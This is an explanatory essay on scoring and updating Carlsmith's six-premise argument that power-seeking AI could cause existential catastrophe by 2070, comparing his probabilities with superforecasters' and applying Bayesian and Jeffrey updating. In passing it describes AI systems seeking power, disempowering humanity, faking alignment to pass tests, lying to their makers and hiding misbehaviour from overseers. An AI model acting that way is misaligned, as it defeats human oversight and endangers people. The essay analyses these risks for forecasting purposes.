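# Scoring and updating multi-step arguments about AI catastrophe as their premises resolve

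## What is a multi-step argument about AI catastrophe, and when does a step resolve?

A multi-step argument about AI catastrophe breaks one large claim, such as that artificial intelligence will end human control of the world by some date, into a series of smaller claims, called premises. A forecaster gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that they all come true. This method is attractive because nobody has a track record of predicting the end of the world, but people do know how to think about some of the steps, such as whether companies will want to build a certain kind of machine.

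The premises also matter because nobody can check the conclusion in time for the answer to be useful. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public alarm that followed. Other people's estimates vary widely. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own number is 10% to 20%, called any such estimate a "wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Extinction would leave nobody to score Hubinger's forecast, and survival through the decade would hardly refute it, since he may have given that outcome a probability of almost 90%.

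In *Conditional Trees*, the forecasting researchers McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They call this the ultimate question, or U. An indicator question, or c, is about an earlier event whose outcome should change the forecast of U. A premise can serve as an indicator question if it resolves early enough and clearly enough, but many premises don't do both.

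### Six premises and their product

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out an argument of this kind with a number on every step. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and gave it a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see how it turned out. In plain words, the argument runs as follows. By 2070:

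1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
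4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Each figure after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the share of cases with B in which A also happens, or P(A and B) divided by P(B). So the 40% on the third premise is his probability that alignment (getting an AI's aims to be what its makers intend) will prove hard if people can build these machines and strongly want to, not his overall probability that it will prove hard.

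Rearranging the definition gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B), and repeating the move for every further premise gives the chain rule:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1 and 2) × … × P(6|1 to 5)

Counting through 1,000 imagined futures illustrates the rule. In 650 of them, people can build the systems by 2070. Of those, 520 also have the strong incentives, and in 208 of the 520 alignment is the much harder task. The trillion-dollar damage occurs in 135 of the 208, humanity loses power in 54 of the 135, and the loss is an existential catastrophe in 51 of the 54. That is about 5% of the original 1,000, the figure in Carlsmith's abstract.

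Carlsmith's 65% chance of trillion-dollar damage from runaway AI is a milder forecast than it would be on its own, because it already assumes a world full of AI systems that are tempting to use but badly aligned. His unconditional probability of that damage, taking all four premises together, is about 14%.

Nor did he put much faith in the total. When he fed in low and high estimates for each premise, the product ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure drifted between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded 5% as a lower bound, because there are other routes: ways for the conclusion to come true although a premise is false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity with no strong incentive at all. For other routes of this kind he would have added a percentage point or two. (Some critics charge that multiplying many steps biases the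 result downwards in any case, a worry he discusses himself.)

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall probability to more than 10%, in a note that left the six premises unchanged. Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't restricted to the six steps, so it is not quite an update of the same number.

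### The superforecasters' version

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the argument. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Twenty-one of them worked through the premises alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters challenged one another and others joined in. It held a last round of updating in May 2023. The group figures below are the medians of everyone's final forecasts.

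| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

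The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the world would arrive at powerful, wanted and hard-to-align machines. Their lower figure in the bottom row comes entirely from the steps after that point, where he gave about a 25% chance of catastrophe and their medians imply about 0.5%, a fifty-fold difference. Writing the argument out in steps makes it possible to see where they disagree. Unfortunately, the steps on which they differ most are the late ones, which will be the last to resolve.

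The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them directly for the probability that all six are true, the median answer was 1%. Part of the explanation is that the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the medians multiply to 25%, but the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. The direct answer can also be the lower figure, as in the September 2022 round, when the medians multiplied to about 0.9% and the median direct answer was 0.3%. And some forecasters gave inconsistent answers. One gave probabilities for the six steps that multiply to 0.4%, but an overall probability of 15%. It seems safest to treat 1%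 as the group's forecast and 0.2% as only the product of the medians, which perhaps no member of the group believed.

### Deadline, threshold, judge

A premise resolves when somebody can declare it true or false under criteria written in advance. The criteria need a deadline, a threshold that separates yes from no, and a judge, such as a statistics office, a panel or a survey of experts. McCaslin and colleagues wrote questions of this kind. One resolves as true if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several listed things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another is whether, by 2050, AI developers will have had to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it showed power-seeking behaviour such as hacking or taking control of financial accounts.

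Carlsmith's premises do not meet this standard. He wrote that they are less precise than forecasting on a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes) would require. He invited others to sharpen them, but warned that an overly precise version can leave out scenarios that matter. The review confirmed that the premises are vague. One superforecaster submitted two forecasts for each question, based on two readings of "strategic awareness". The group as a whole gave an 80% probability that Carlsmith's systems would be feasible by 2070, but only 40% that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, though it is not obvious that the definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

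The premise about damage comes closest of the six to having a measurable threshold, which is a trillion dollars (in 2021 money). That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, which Carlsmith puts at about $770 billion. One estimate of the cost of Covid-19 to the United States is $16 trillion. Economists know how to add up such costs, but the damage counts only if it came from the AI systems' own misdirected pursuit of power, and a judge would have to decide whether it did. If criminals used an AI agent to wreck a banking system and the agent then went further than they had asked, the judge would have to apportion the losses between the criminals and the agent.

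The premise that alignment is much harder does not specify how much harder. It also compares the difficulty of two engineering projects, and there may never be a serious attempt at the safer one. McCaslin and colleagues offer a checkable substitute. Their question resolves as true if, by 2070, there is no AI system that has very general abilities, does well on the best available tests of alignment, and counts as aligned in surveys of experts. This version has a deadline, a threshold and a judge, but it measures something slightly different from the original premise. On Carlsmith's account, a dangerous system could look attractive by pretending to be more aligned than it is. If it pretended well enough, it would pass the tests and satisfy the experts, and the question would wrongly resolve as false.

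No rewording would let the sixth premise resolve as a forecast. Whether the permanent loss of human power is an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems would do with the future and partly on how good that future would be, which is a question of ethics. Someone who expects the AI systems to lead happy and worthwhile lives may reject the premise while agreeing about every fact. The superforecasters gave the premise 40% and Carlsmith gave it 95%. Much of that gap may be a disagreement about value rather than about facts, and a judge could not settle such a disagreement at any date.

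The form of the argument creates two further problems. First, a premise with a deadline can resolve as true in any year, but it can resolve as false only when the deadline passes, which may take decades. The fifth premise is even harder to resolve because it includes the word "permanently", and no deadline is late enough to confirm that. Second, each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so if an early premise fails, the later forecasts are never tested. For example, if nobody can build the systems by 2070, there will be no way to check the 65% probability assigned to what they would have done.

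### Learning from an answer

When an indicator question does resolve, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of any hypothesis that bears on it. For a hypothesis H and an observed event E, the rule is

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Bayes' rule is easier to use in odds form. The odds of a hypothesis H after an event E are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E|H) / P(E|not H), which is the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

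Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 10% to the view that power-seeking AI is very hard to prevent and 90% to the view that it is manageable. On the "very hard" view, there is a 60% chance that by the deadline some developer will have to destroy an AI that has begun to gather resources for itself. On the "manageable" view, the chance is 20%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, and the forecaster's 10% rises to 25%. If the deadline passes without it, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, so the odds drop to 1 to 18, and the 10% falls to about 5%.

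The calculation does not include how alarming the event is. If both views had given the event a 60% probability, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the forecaster should not update at all. Arguments about whether an incident "confirms" the case for catastrophe often go wrong because people ask only how well the incident fits their own view, and not how strongly the other side expected it.

When a premise resolves, people want to know what to believe now and who forecast well, and the two questions can have different answers. Suppose the first three of Carlsmith's premises come true and trillion-dollar damage follows. He gave the damage 65% and the superforecasters gave it 25%, so he would score better on that step, but his 40% for what comes after could still be far too high. Someone also has to decide, before any answers are in, which questions are worth asking. The premise about incentives,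 which Carlsmith gave 80% and the superforecasters 90%, shows how much these three matters can differ. If it comes true, both will score well, but neither will have learned much about the other's mistakes, and their disagreement over what the machines will do once deployed will remain.

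## How should the conclusion's probability change when a premise comes true, fails or stays open?

If everyone agrees before 2070 that companies can build the AI systems Carlsmith described, his first premise has come true, and its probability rises from 65% to 100%. If his other estimates stay the same, the probability of his conclusion rises from 5% to about 7.7%, which is 5% divided by 0.65.

### When a premise comes true

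All six premises can hold only in futures where the first one holds. News that it holds therefore rules out some futures without touching any of those in which the whole argument comes true. On Carlsmith's numbers, 51 futures in 1,000 reach the end of the chain. Once the systems are feasible, 350 of the 1,000 drop out, and 51 out of the remaining 650 is about 8%. In symbols, where c is the premise that has resolved as true,

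P(all six|c) = P(all six and c) / P(c) = P(all six) / P(c)

The second step works because "all six and c" means the same as "all six" when c is one of the six. So the forecaster divides the old product by the probability of the premise that came true, which removes that premise from the multiplication. If several premises come true in order, the forecaster divides by each one's probability in turn.

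| Premises true so far | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.2% | 4.9 |
| Systems are feasible | 7.9% | 0.3% | 7.6 |
| … and strong incentives | 9.9% | 0.3% | 9.6 |
| … and alignment much harder | 24.7% | 0.5% | 24.2 |
| … and trillion-dollar damage | 38% | 2% | 36 |

(The superforecasters' column starts from the product of their medians, not from their direct answer of 1%.)

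When the first three premises come true, Carlsmith's probability for the conclusion grows almost fivefold, while the superforecasters' grows about two and a half times. Theirs grows less because they already thought those premises likelier than he did. The gap between the two widens from 5 percentage points to 24, although none of the three events would have greatly surprised either side.

The gap widens because the disagreement is about the last three premises, to which Carlsmith gave a combined probability of 24.7% and the superforecasters 0.5%. While the early premises were in doubt, each side also multiplied by the chance that those premises would come true (21% for Carlsmith, 42% for the superforecasters), which made both figures smaller and brought them closer together. Once the early premises come true, that factor is divided out and the figures move apart. AI progress alone should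 therefore widen the gap between the two camps, at least until the late premises begin to resolve. Trillion-dollar damage would be the first event to surprise the superforecasters much more than it would surprise Carlsmith, and it would quadruple their figure.

The rule assumes that the forecaster has learned that the premise is true and nothing else that matters. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983) that conditioning on a proposition is right only if the forecaster now fully believes it and the news hasn't changed how probable any other proposition is given that one. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to alignment being hard if the systems are feasible and wanted, so the rule applies to his chain only if he would still give it 40% after learning that they are.

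The 40% may well no longer be right once the premise comes true, because it was an average over the different dates and ways that could happen, and the forecaster now knows which one did. If a company rushes out the systems in 2030 to beat its rivals, there is less time for alignment research, and more time before 2070 for things to go wrong, than if a cautious government project produces them in 2065. The way one premise came true can also be evidence about the next if both depend on a hidden common cause, such as general carelessness in the industry. Dividing out the premise's probability is therefore best used as a baseline, and a forecaster who reaches a different number should be able to name what else they learned.

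The rule is also useful before any premise has resolved. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023), Carlsmith applied it to his own report, which had given a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that the systems would exist. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe once the systems exist. He imagined facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, so he concluded that the 5% had been too low. If he expected to be at 20% by then, for example, he should already have been at 13% or more, since 65% of 20% is 13%.

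Carlsmith generally trusts his later self's estimate, because his later self will have much more data. He accepts, though, that fear on the day can be a poor guide. People with a phobia of flying know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board, and it would be silly of them to raise it in advance. He therefore calls it a judgement call how far to trust the later estimate.

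### How far can one premise move anybody?

Dividing out gives the exact answer for the chain. For the ultimate question, which may come true by other routes, it gives a ceiling:

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

P(U|c) can be at most P(U)/P(c), because P(U|c) is P(U and c) divided by P(c), and "U and c" cannot be more probable than U alone. It equals P(U)/P(c) only if U is impossible without c.

Because of this ceiling, a premise that forecasters already expected can raise their estimates only slightly when it comes true. The superforecasters gave 90% to the premise about strong incentives, so its coming true can multiply their estimate of catastrophe by at most 1.11, for example from 9% to 10%. If they start from the group's direct answer of 1%, the first three premises together can raise it to at most 2.4%. An indicator question to which a forecaster gives 10% leaves room for a tenfold rise, though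 it doesn't guarantee one.

The same inequality also limits how much forecasters can expect to change their minds. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should see more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. Someone at 1% on catastrophe, for example, has to be at least 90% sure of never reasonably reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. At that estimate, Thorstad should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever finding evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. The limit also applies to very high estimates. Someone at 99.99%, the number Roman Yampolskiy has given, should see at most a 1% chance that good evidence will ever bring their estimate down to 99%.

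These limits apply to a forecaster who reasons consistently and expects to go on doing so. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable should follow Carlsmith's advice and just say "oops", rather than defend the old number.

### When a premise fails

If any premise fails, the product drops to zero, since an argument that needs six true premises gets nowhere with five. The ultimate question does not drop to zero with it, because the other routes remain. The forecaster's existing numbers already determine how much probability survives:

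P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives the ultimate question (U) a probability of 6%, a premise (c) 40%, and U 13% if the premise comes true. Futures in which the premise comes true contribute 40% of 13%, or 5.2 percentage points, to the 6%. The other 0.8 points come from the 60% of futures in which it fails, so P(U|not c) is 0.8/60, or about 1.3%. If the premise fails, the forecast therefore drops by more than three-quarters, from 6% to about 1.3%. If the premise comes true, the forecast rises to 13%. It would rise to the maximum of 15% (6/40) only if all 6 points came from futures in which the premise comes true.

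This sum is worth doing before the premise resolves, because people's numbers often don't fit together. If the 6% were 5% and the other two figures stayed the same, the formula would return a negative probability. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes an expert who starts with 10% for the ultimate question. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is and what they would believe with and without it. Combined, these answers give 13%. Molly considers the mismatch useful because it shows that thinking about the related event has changed the expert's mind.

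Carlsmith treated the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound, but thought it too low by only a percentage point or two. If all of that extra probability lies in futures where at least one of the first three premises fails, which on his numbers is 79% of futures, then learning of such a failure would leave his probability of catastrophe between 1.3% and 2.5%. That fits his remark that he would feel a lot less worried, "at least for the next half-century", if a premise proved false. A premise that has not come true by 2070 may still do so in 2075, so after a failure, a forecaster whose question runs to 2100 has to assign a higher probability than one whose question ends in 2070, as Carlsmith's does.

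The probability that remains also depends on which premise failed. If nobody can build the systems, most other routes to catastrophe are ruled out too, though Carlsmith allows that machines falling short of his definition might still seek power. Failure of the incentives premise rules out less. In an appendix, he shortens the argument to three premises, leaves out incentives, and lowers the probability of hard alignment from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. Since he gave strong incentives 80%, the two figures imply that he would put hard alignment at about 15% without them (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). His figures therefore support a lower probability of catastrophe if the incentives premise fails, but not a probability of zero.

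The wording of the final question also matters. Carlsmith's extra point or two covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves, not people who use AI to seize power, so a forecast of catastrophe from AI of every kind needs a larger allowance. The superforecasters gave 1% for all six premises by 2070, but 6% for existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. They gave that arrival a 40% chance, so the two together come to 2.4%, not counting futures in which it arrives later. Some of the increase must come from the extra 130 years and some from other routes, but their answers aren't enough to work out how much comes from each.

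### While the deadline is still ahead

For most of the time until 2070, the news about a premise with that deadline will be that nothing has happened yet. That is evidence, and its weight depends on how much the forecaster had expected to happen by now. Suppose someone gave the first premise 65% by 2070 and 35% by 2045. If 2045 arrives without the systems, the 35% of futures in which they came early are gone. The remaining 65% of futures include 30% in which the systems arrive between 2045 and 2070:

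P(by 2070|not by 2045) = (65% − 35%) / (100% − 35%) = 46%

If Carlsmith's other probabilities stay the same, the product falls from 5.1% to 3.6%. It should probably fall further, because the later premises have the same deadline, and systems that first appear in 2065 would have only five years to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage and disempower everyone. The delay may also have given alignment researchers an extra 20 years.

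A forecaster who gave only the 65% can fill in the rest with an assumption. The simplest is a constant hazard, meaning that the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* (2022) shows that, under this assumption, if the probability of the event not happening before the deadline is p today, then after some time passes without the event, that probability becomes p raised to the power of the fraction of the time that remains. For example, in the middle of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy would not meet for peace talks before 2023. With half of the period gone and no meeting, 80% becomes the square root of 0.8, or 89%, and the chance of a meeting falls from 20% to 11%.

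For Carlsmith's 65%, given in 2021, a constant hazard means a chance of about 2% a year. If the premise still hasn't come true by 2045, the figure falls to 41%, a little lower than the 46% above, because a constant hazard puts more of the probability in the early years. Many premises about AI are probably more likely to come true in the later years. The same post uses the example of India's nuclear arsenal, then at about 160 warheads. India must build the 161st and the 162nd before it can reach 200, so a forecaster learns very little from an early lack of success. Someone who thinks that powerful AI needs a long series of separate advances may reasonably keep nearly all of their 65% for decades, and then lower it quickly as 2070 approaches. They should say so at the start, because a forecaster who can decide in 2045 that the real danger was always going to come later can never be shown to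 be wrong.

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, observes that tomorrow's figure for such a forecast will very likely be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance of being much higher. A long run of small decreases therefore does not show that the forecaster started too high. Going straight to zero would be a mistake, because it would ignore the small chance of a large increase. The pattern of small decreases holds only for questions with a deadline. If the question is which of two events will come first, such as a reliable test for deception or the first seriously deceptive system, the estimate can rise, fall or stay the same while neither has happened.

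### Why early tallies flatter the argument

The same lopsidedness distorts any count of how forecasts have fared so far. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 separate premises a 35% chance of coming true by 2045 and a 65% chance of coming true by 2070. In 2045, about 35 will have come true and none will have failed, because none can fail before 2070. Someone who looks only at the resolved premises will see only successes and wrongly conclude that 65% was far too low.

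Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect with a simulation. He generated 100,000 events that could happen at any time, gave each a random deadline, and simulated a perfect forecaster who knew each event's true probability. He then checked the forecasts against the outcomes known at ten successive dates. The forecasts appeared too low at every date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

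The distortion also appears in real data. Lehmann analyzed 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines that had not yet passed, and all 35 had resolved because the event had already happened. (One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026.) Including those 35 raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points, even though they made up only 1.7% of the questions. The distortion could be much larger in a collection of long-range AI forecasts, where most deadlines are decades away.

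*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* reports that, of 41 questions asking for the date of some AI event, seven had resolved, six of them early. AI may be moving faster than forecasters thought, but these results don't show that it is, because the other 34 questions were still open and any events among them that turn out to be late could not yet be counted. To judge speed, one would have to compare the seven resolved questions with the number that forecasters had expected to resolve by that date.

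Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, including those that have already come true. For a 2070 deadline, that means waiting until 2070, which is too late for anyone who has to act sooner. He thinks it is better to collect probabilities for each year from the start. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and in 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, where the Survey had given less than a 10% chance of anything above 6.7 by 2038. Nobody can yet tell from the 30-year figure alone whether this counts against the forecasts, but yearly figures would let anyone compare the number of earthquakes so far with the number expected by now. Carlsmith's premises have the same defect, and adding a few intermediate dates would fix it and make it possible to score a forecaster before the final deadline.

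### When people dispute whether it happened

Some premises will resolve ambiguously. For example, a panel may split, or a company may deny that its AI did what investigators say it did, leaving the forecaster 70% sure that the premise has come true. In that case, it would be wrong either to divide the premise's probability out of the product or to set the product to zero.

Jeffrey worked out what to do instead, first in a book of 1965. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* he uses the example of a recording of Shakespeare. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and think the two equally likely. Then you hear the voice, and you are about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something in the sound justified the change, but you couldn't put it into a sentence and condition on that sentence. Now consider whether the reader, whoever he was, loved Vivien Leigh. You thought this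 likely of Olivier and unlikely of Gielgud, and nothing in the voice has altered either opinion. So you keep both and change only the weights. For a disputed premise, Jeffrey's rule is

new P(U) = new P(c) × P(U|c) + new P(not c) × P(U|not c)

The forecaster who was at 6% would go to 13% if the premise came true and to 1.3% if it failed. If the forecaster is 70% sure that it came true, the new estimate is 70% of 13% plus 30% of 1.3%, or 9.5%. If an inquiry later settles whether it came true, the forecaster moves to 13% or 1.3%.

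The rule is valid only if the two conditional forecasts really do stay put, which Jeffrey calls rigidity. Disputed cases are just where they may not. Suppose that the first three of Carlsmith's premises have come true, and that a forecaster divides the possibilities like this (the 65% and the 38% follow from his numbers, and the others are invented):

| What happens | Probability beforehand | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
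|---|---|---|
| AI systems do the damage in pursuit of their own power | 65% | 38% |
| Criminals using AI do the damage | 5% | 10% |
| No damage on that scale | 30% | 2% |

The overall chance of catastrophe starts at 25.8%. Then a trillion dollars' worth of damage occurs, and the evidence leaves the forecaster 60% sure that the AI systems acted for themselves and 40% sure that criminals were to blame. If the forecaster combines the last two rows as "the premise is false", the average chance of catastrophe in those rows is 3.1%, and Jeffrey's rule gives an overall chance of 24.1%, which is lower than before the disaster. If the rows are kept separate, the overall chance rises slightly to 26.8%. The first calculation is wrong because the 3.1% average mostly reflects worlds in which little had happened, and the forecaster now knows that the damage has occurred. Jeffrey's rule works with any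 number of rows, so forecasters can avoid this error by listing the intermediate cases separately before they occur.

### Conservation of expected evidence

All of these updates obey one constraint. Rearranging the formula for P(U) gives

P(c) × [P(U|c) − P(U)] = P(not c) × [P(U) − P(U|not c)]

The left side is the rise in the estimate if the premise comes true, multiplied by the probability that it does. The right side is the fall if the premise fails, multiplied by the probability that it fails. For the forecaster at 6%, the premise has a 40% chance of coming true, which would raise the estimate by 7 points, and a 60% chance of failing, which would lower it by about 4.7 points. Both products are 2.8 points. If the estimate would rise when the premise comes true, it has to fall when the premise fails, and the less likely outcome has to move it further.

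Probability theorists call this the law of total expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, calls it *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in his 2007 essay of that name. He begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the courts' reasoning in 1631. The courts treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches take care to seem virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison as evidence of witchcraft. Spee had seen enough trials to know that no behaviour could have counted in a woman's favour, though each inference might seem plausible to someone who saw only one trial.

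Conservation of expected evidence allows a forecaster to predict the likely direction of an update. Carlsmith, who credits the example to the researcher Katja Grace, imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers should think it 80% likely that they'll pass the spot, see no sign, and raise their estimate to 10%. The 20% chance that they'll see the sign and drop to zero balances this. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless can likewise expect to grow somewhat more worried as it arrives. They cannot expect to go from 8% to 50% merely because it arrived as they predicted.

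The principle applies to other people's opinions as well as to events. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith admits that he would have become more confident in his view if the superforecasters had been more worried than he was. They were less worried, so he had to move at least somewhat towards their view. Because he had somewhat expected their numbers to be lower, he could justify a smaller change.

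The principle is hardest to follow when a theory predicts that evidence for it will be missing. Carlsmith calls early, containable cases in which an AI, say, lies to people or breaks out of a test environment "warning shots", and he thinks they should worry us. He also argues that more capable systems may produce fewer of them because they will better judge what people would catch. Both claims can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives warning shots a 50% chance by some date if alignment is hard and 40% if it is easy. Seeing none by then multiplies the odds of hard alignment by 50/60. This is only slightly reassuring, and the possibility of concealment is a good reason for the reduction to be small. For the absence of warning shots to raise the probability of hard alignment, the forecaster must think they are less likely if alignment is hard than if it is easy. In that case, catching an AI lying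 to its makers should lower that probability.

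## Does splitting the argument into steps make the answer too low?

Dividing a product by a premise's probability gives a sensible answer only if the product was sensible. Several of the people most worried about AI think totals like Carlsmith's 5% are far too low, and they blame splitting the argument into steps.

In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky named the charge and gave its standard example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a fuller statement of the charge. Trump won the nomination.

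Nate Soares, who later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His own figure for catastrophe by 2070 was 77%, and he thought even that a bit low. The charge contains three claims about how people go wrong:

- They don't update enough on the earlier steps when they estimate the later ones.
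- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra step drags the product down.
- They treat steps as required when the outcome can happen without them.

These claims are about people's habits and may be true of only some forecasters. They don't affect the chain rule, which holds for any number of steps as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

Silver's forecast is only weak evidence for them. Yudkowsky chose it after it had gone wrong, and Arbital allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. The 25% that Silver gave the last two stages together does look bad. Had he used 75%, his total would have been 4.7% instead of 1.6%, so the mistake lowered it by a factor of three. Even that slightly overstates the mistake, because traders in the March markets knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, not just that he had.

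### Updating on the earlier steps

Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities can make the answer much too low when the premises share a hidden cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI industry has a 20% chance of being reckless and an 80% chance of being careful. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of coming true if the industry is reckless and a 40% chance if it is careful. Each premise on its own therefore has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But each premise that comes true makes recklessness more likely, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% for the first premise to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87% for the rest. Their product is 11%.

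Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know this fall short, because imagining a surprise moves them less than living through one. Carlsmith noted the same difficulty in his report, and he nearly conceded the point on one premise. Soares argued that few AI systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering revising his probability for the fifth premise, the loss of human power, to reflect a closer link with the damage. Raising it from 40% to 80% would have doubled his overall probability.

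*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) looked for the problem in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for its six premises. It converted these to log-odds and calculated the correlation for each of the 15 pairs of premises. Thirteen of the correlations were positive. If each sign were a coin toss, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

The author tells readers to put almost no trust in this. The 15 correlations reuse the same six sets of answers, so they aren't independent. A low probability of getting the result by luck also doesn't mean the theory is probably right. The author wonders, too, whether the post would have included the check if the result had gone the other way. The author also adjusted the data, leaving out one anonymous reviewer and spreading Soares's answers to a three-step version of the argument evenly over the six premises. That put him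 at about 97% or 98% on five of them. In a small group, one person who is that confident about nearly every premise can make most of the correlations positive.

A more basic problem is that a correlation between reviewers' estimates shows only that people who are gloomy about one step tend to be gloomy about the others, perhaps just by temperament. It doesn't show that the events themselves are correlated. If reviewers agreed exactly on the probabilities of six premises that depend heavily on one another, the check would find no correlation. Reviewers' disagreements matter to a forecaster's own conditional probabilities only if the forecaster is unsure which reviewer to believe.

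### Reluctance to say 95%

Soares points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that his numbers came mostly from this drift.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by writing a three-premise version of the argument. He gave the premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If splitting the argument into six steps had made his answer too low, the shorter version should have given a considerably higher one. But this is a weak test, because he already knew his six-step answer and was trying to be consistent. When Soares ran the test on himself, his answer fell from 77% with three steps to 69% with six.

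A health economist surveyed 42 readers of AI risk forums in 2022 and found that their direct estimates of catastrophe roughly matched the product of their answers to the steps. The superforecasters' direct answer of 1% was above their 0.2% product, but in their first round the direct answer was below the product. Splitting the argument into steps may well lower the answer, but none of these comparisons shows an effect big enough to turn 77% into 5%.

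Splitting the argument into six steps also doesn't have to produce a low number. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave Carlsmith's six premises 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, for a total of 30%. Most of the difference between his total and Carlsmith's comes from the premises about the difficulty of alignment and the loss of human power. People can give reasons for disagreeing about those premises, so they are a better place to look for an error than the number of steps.

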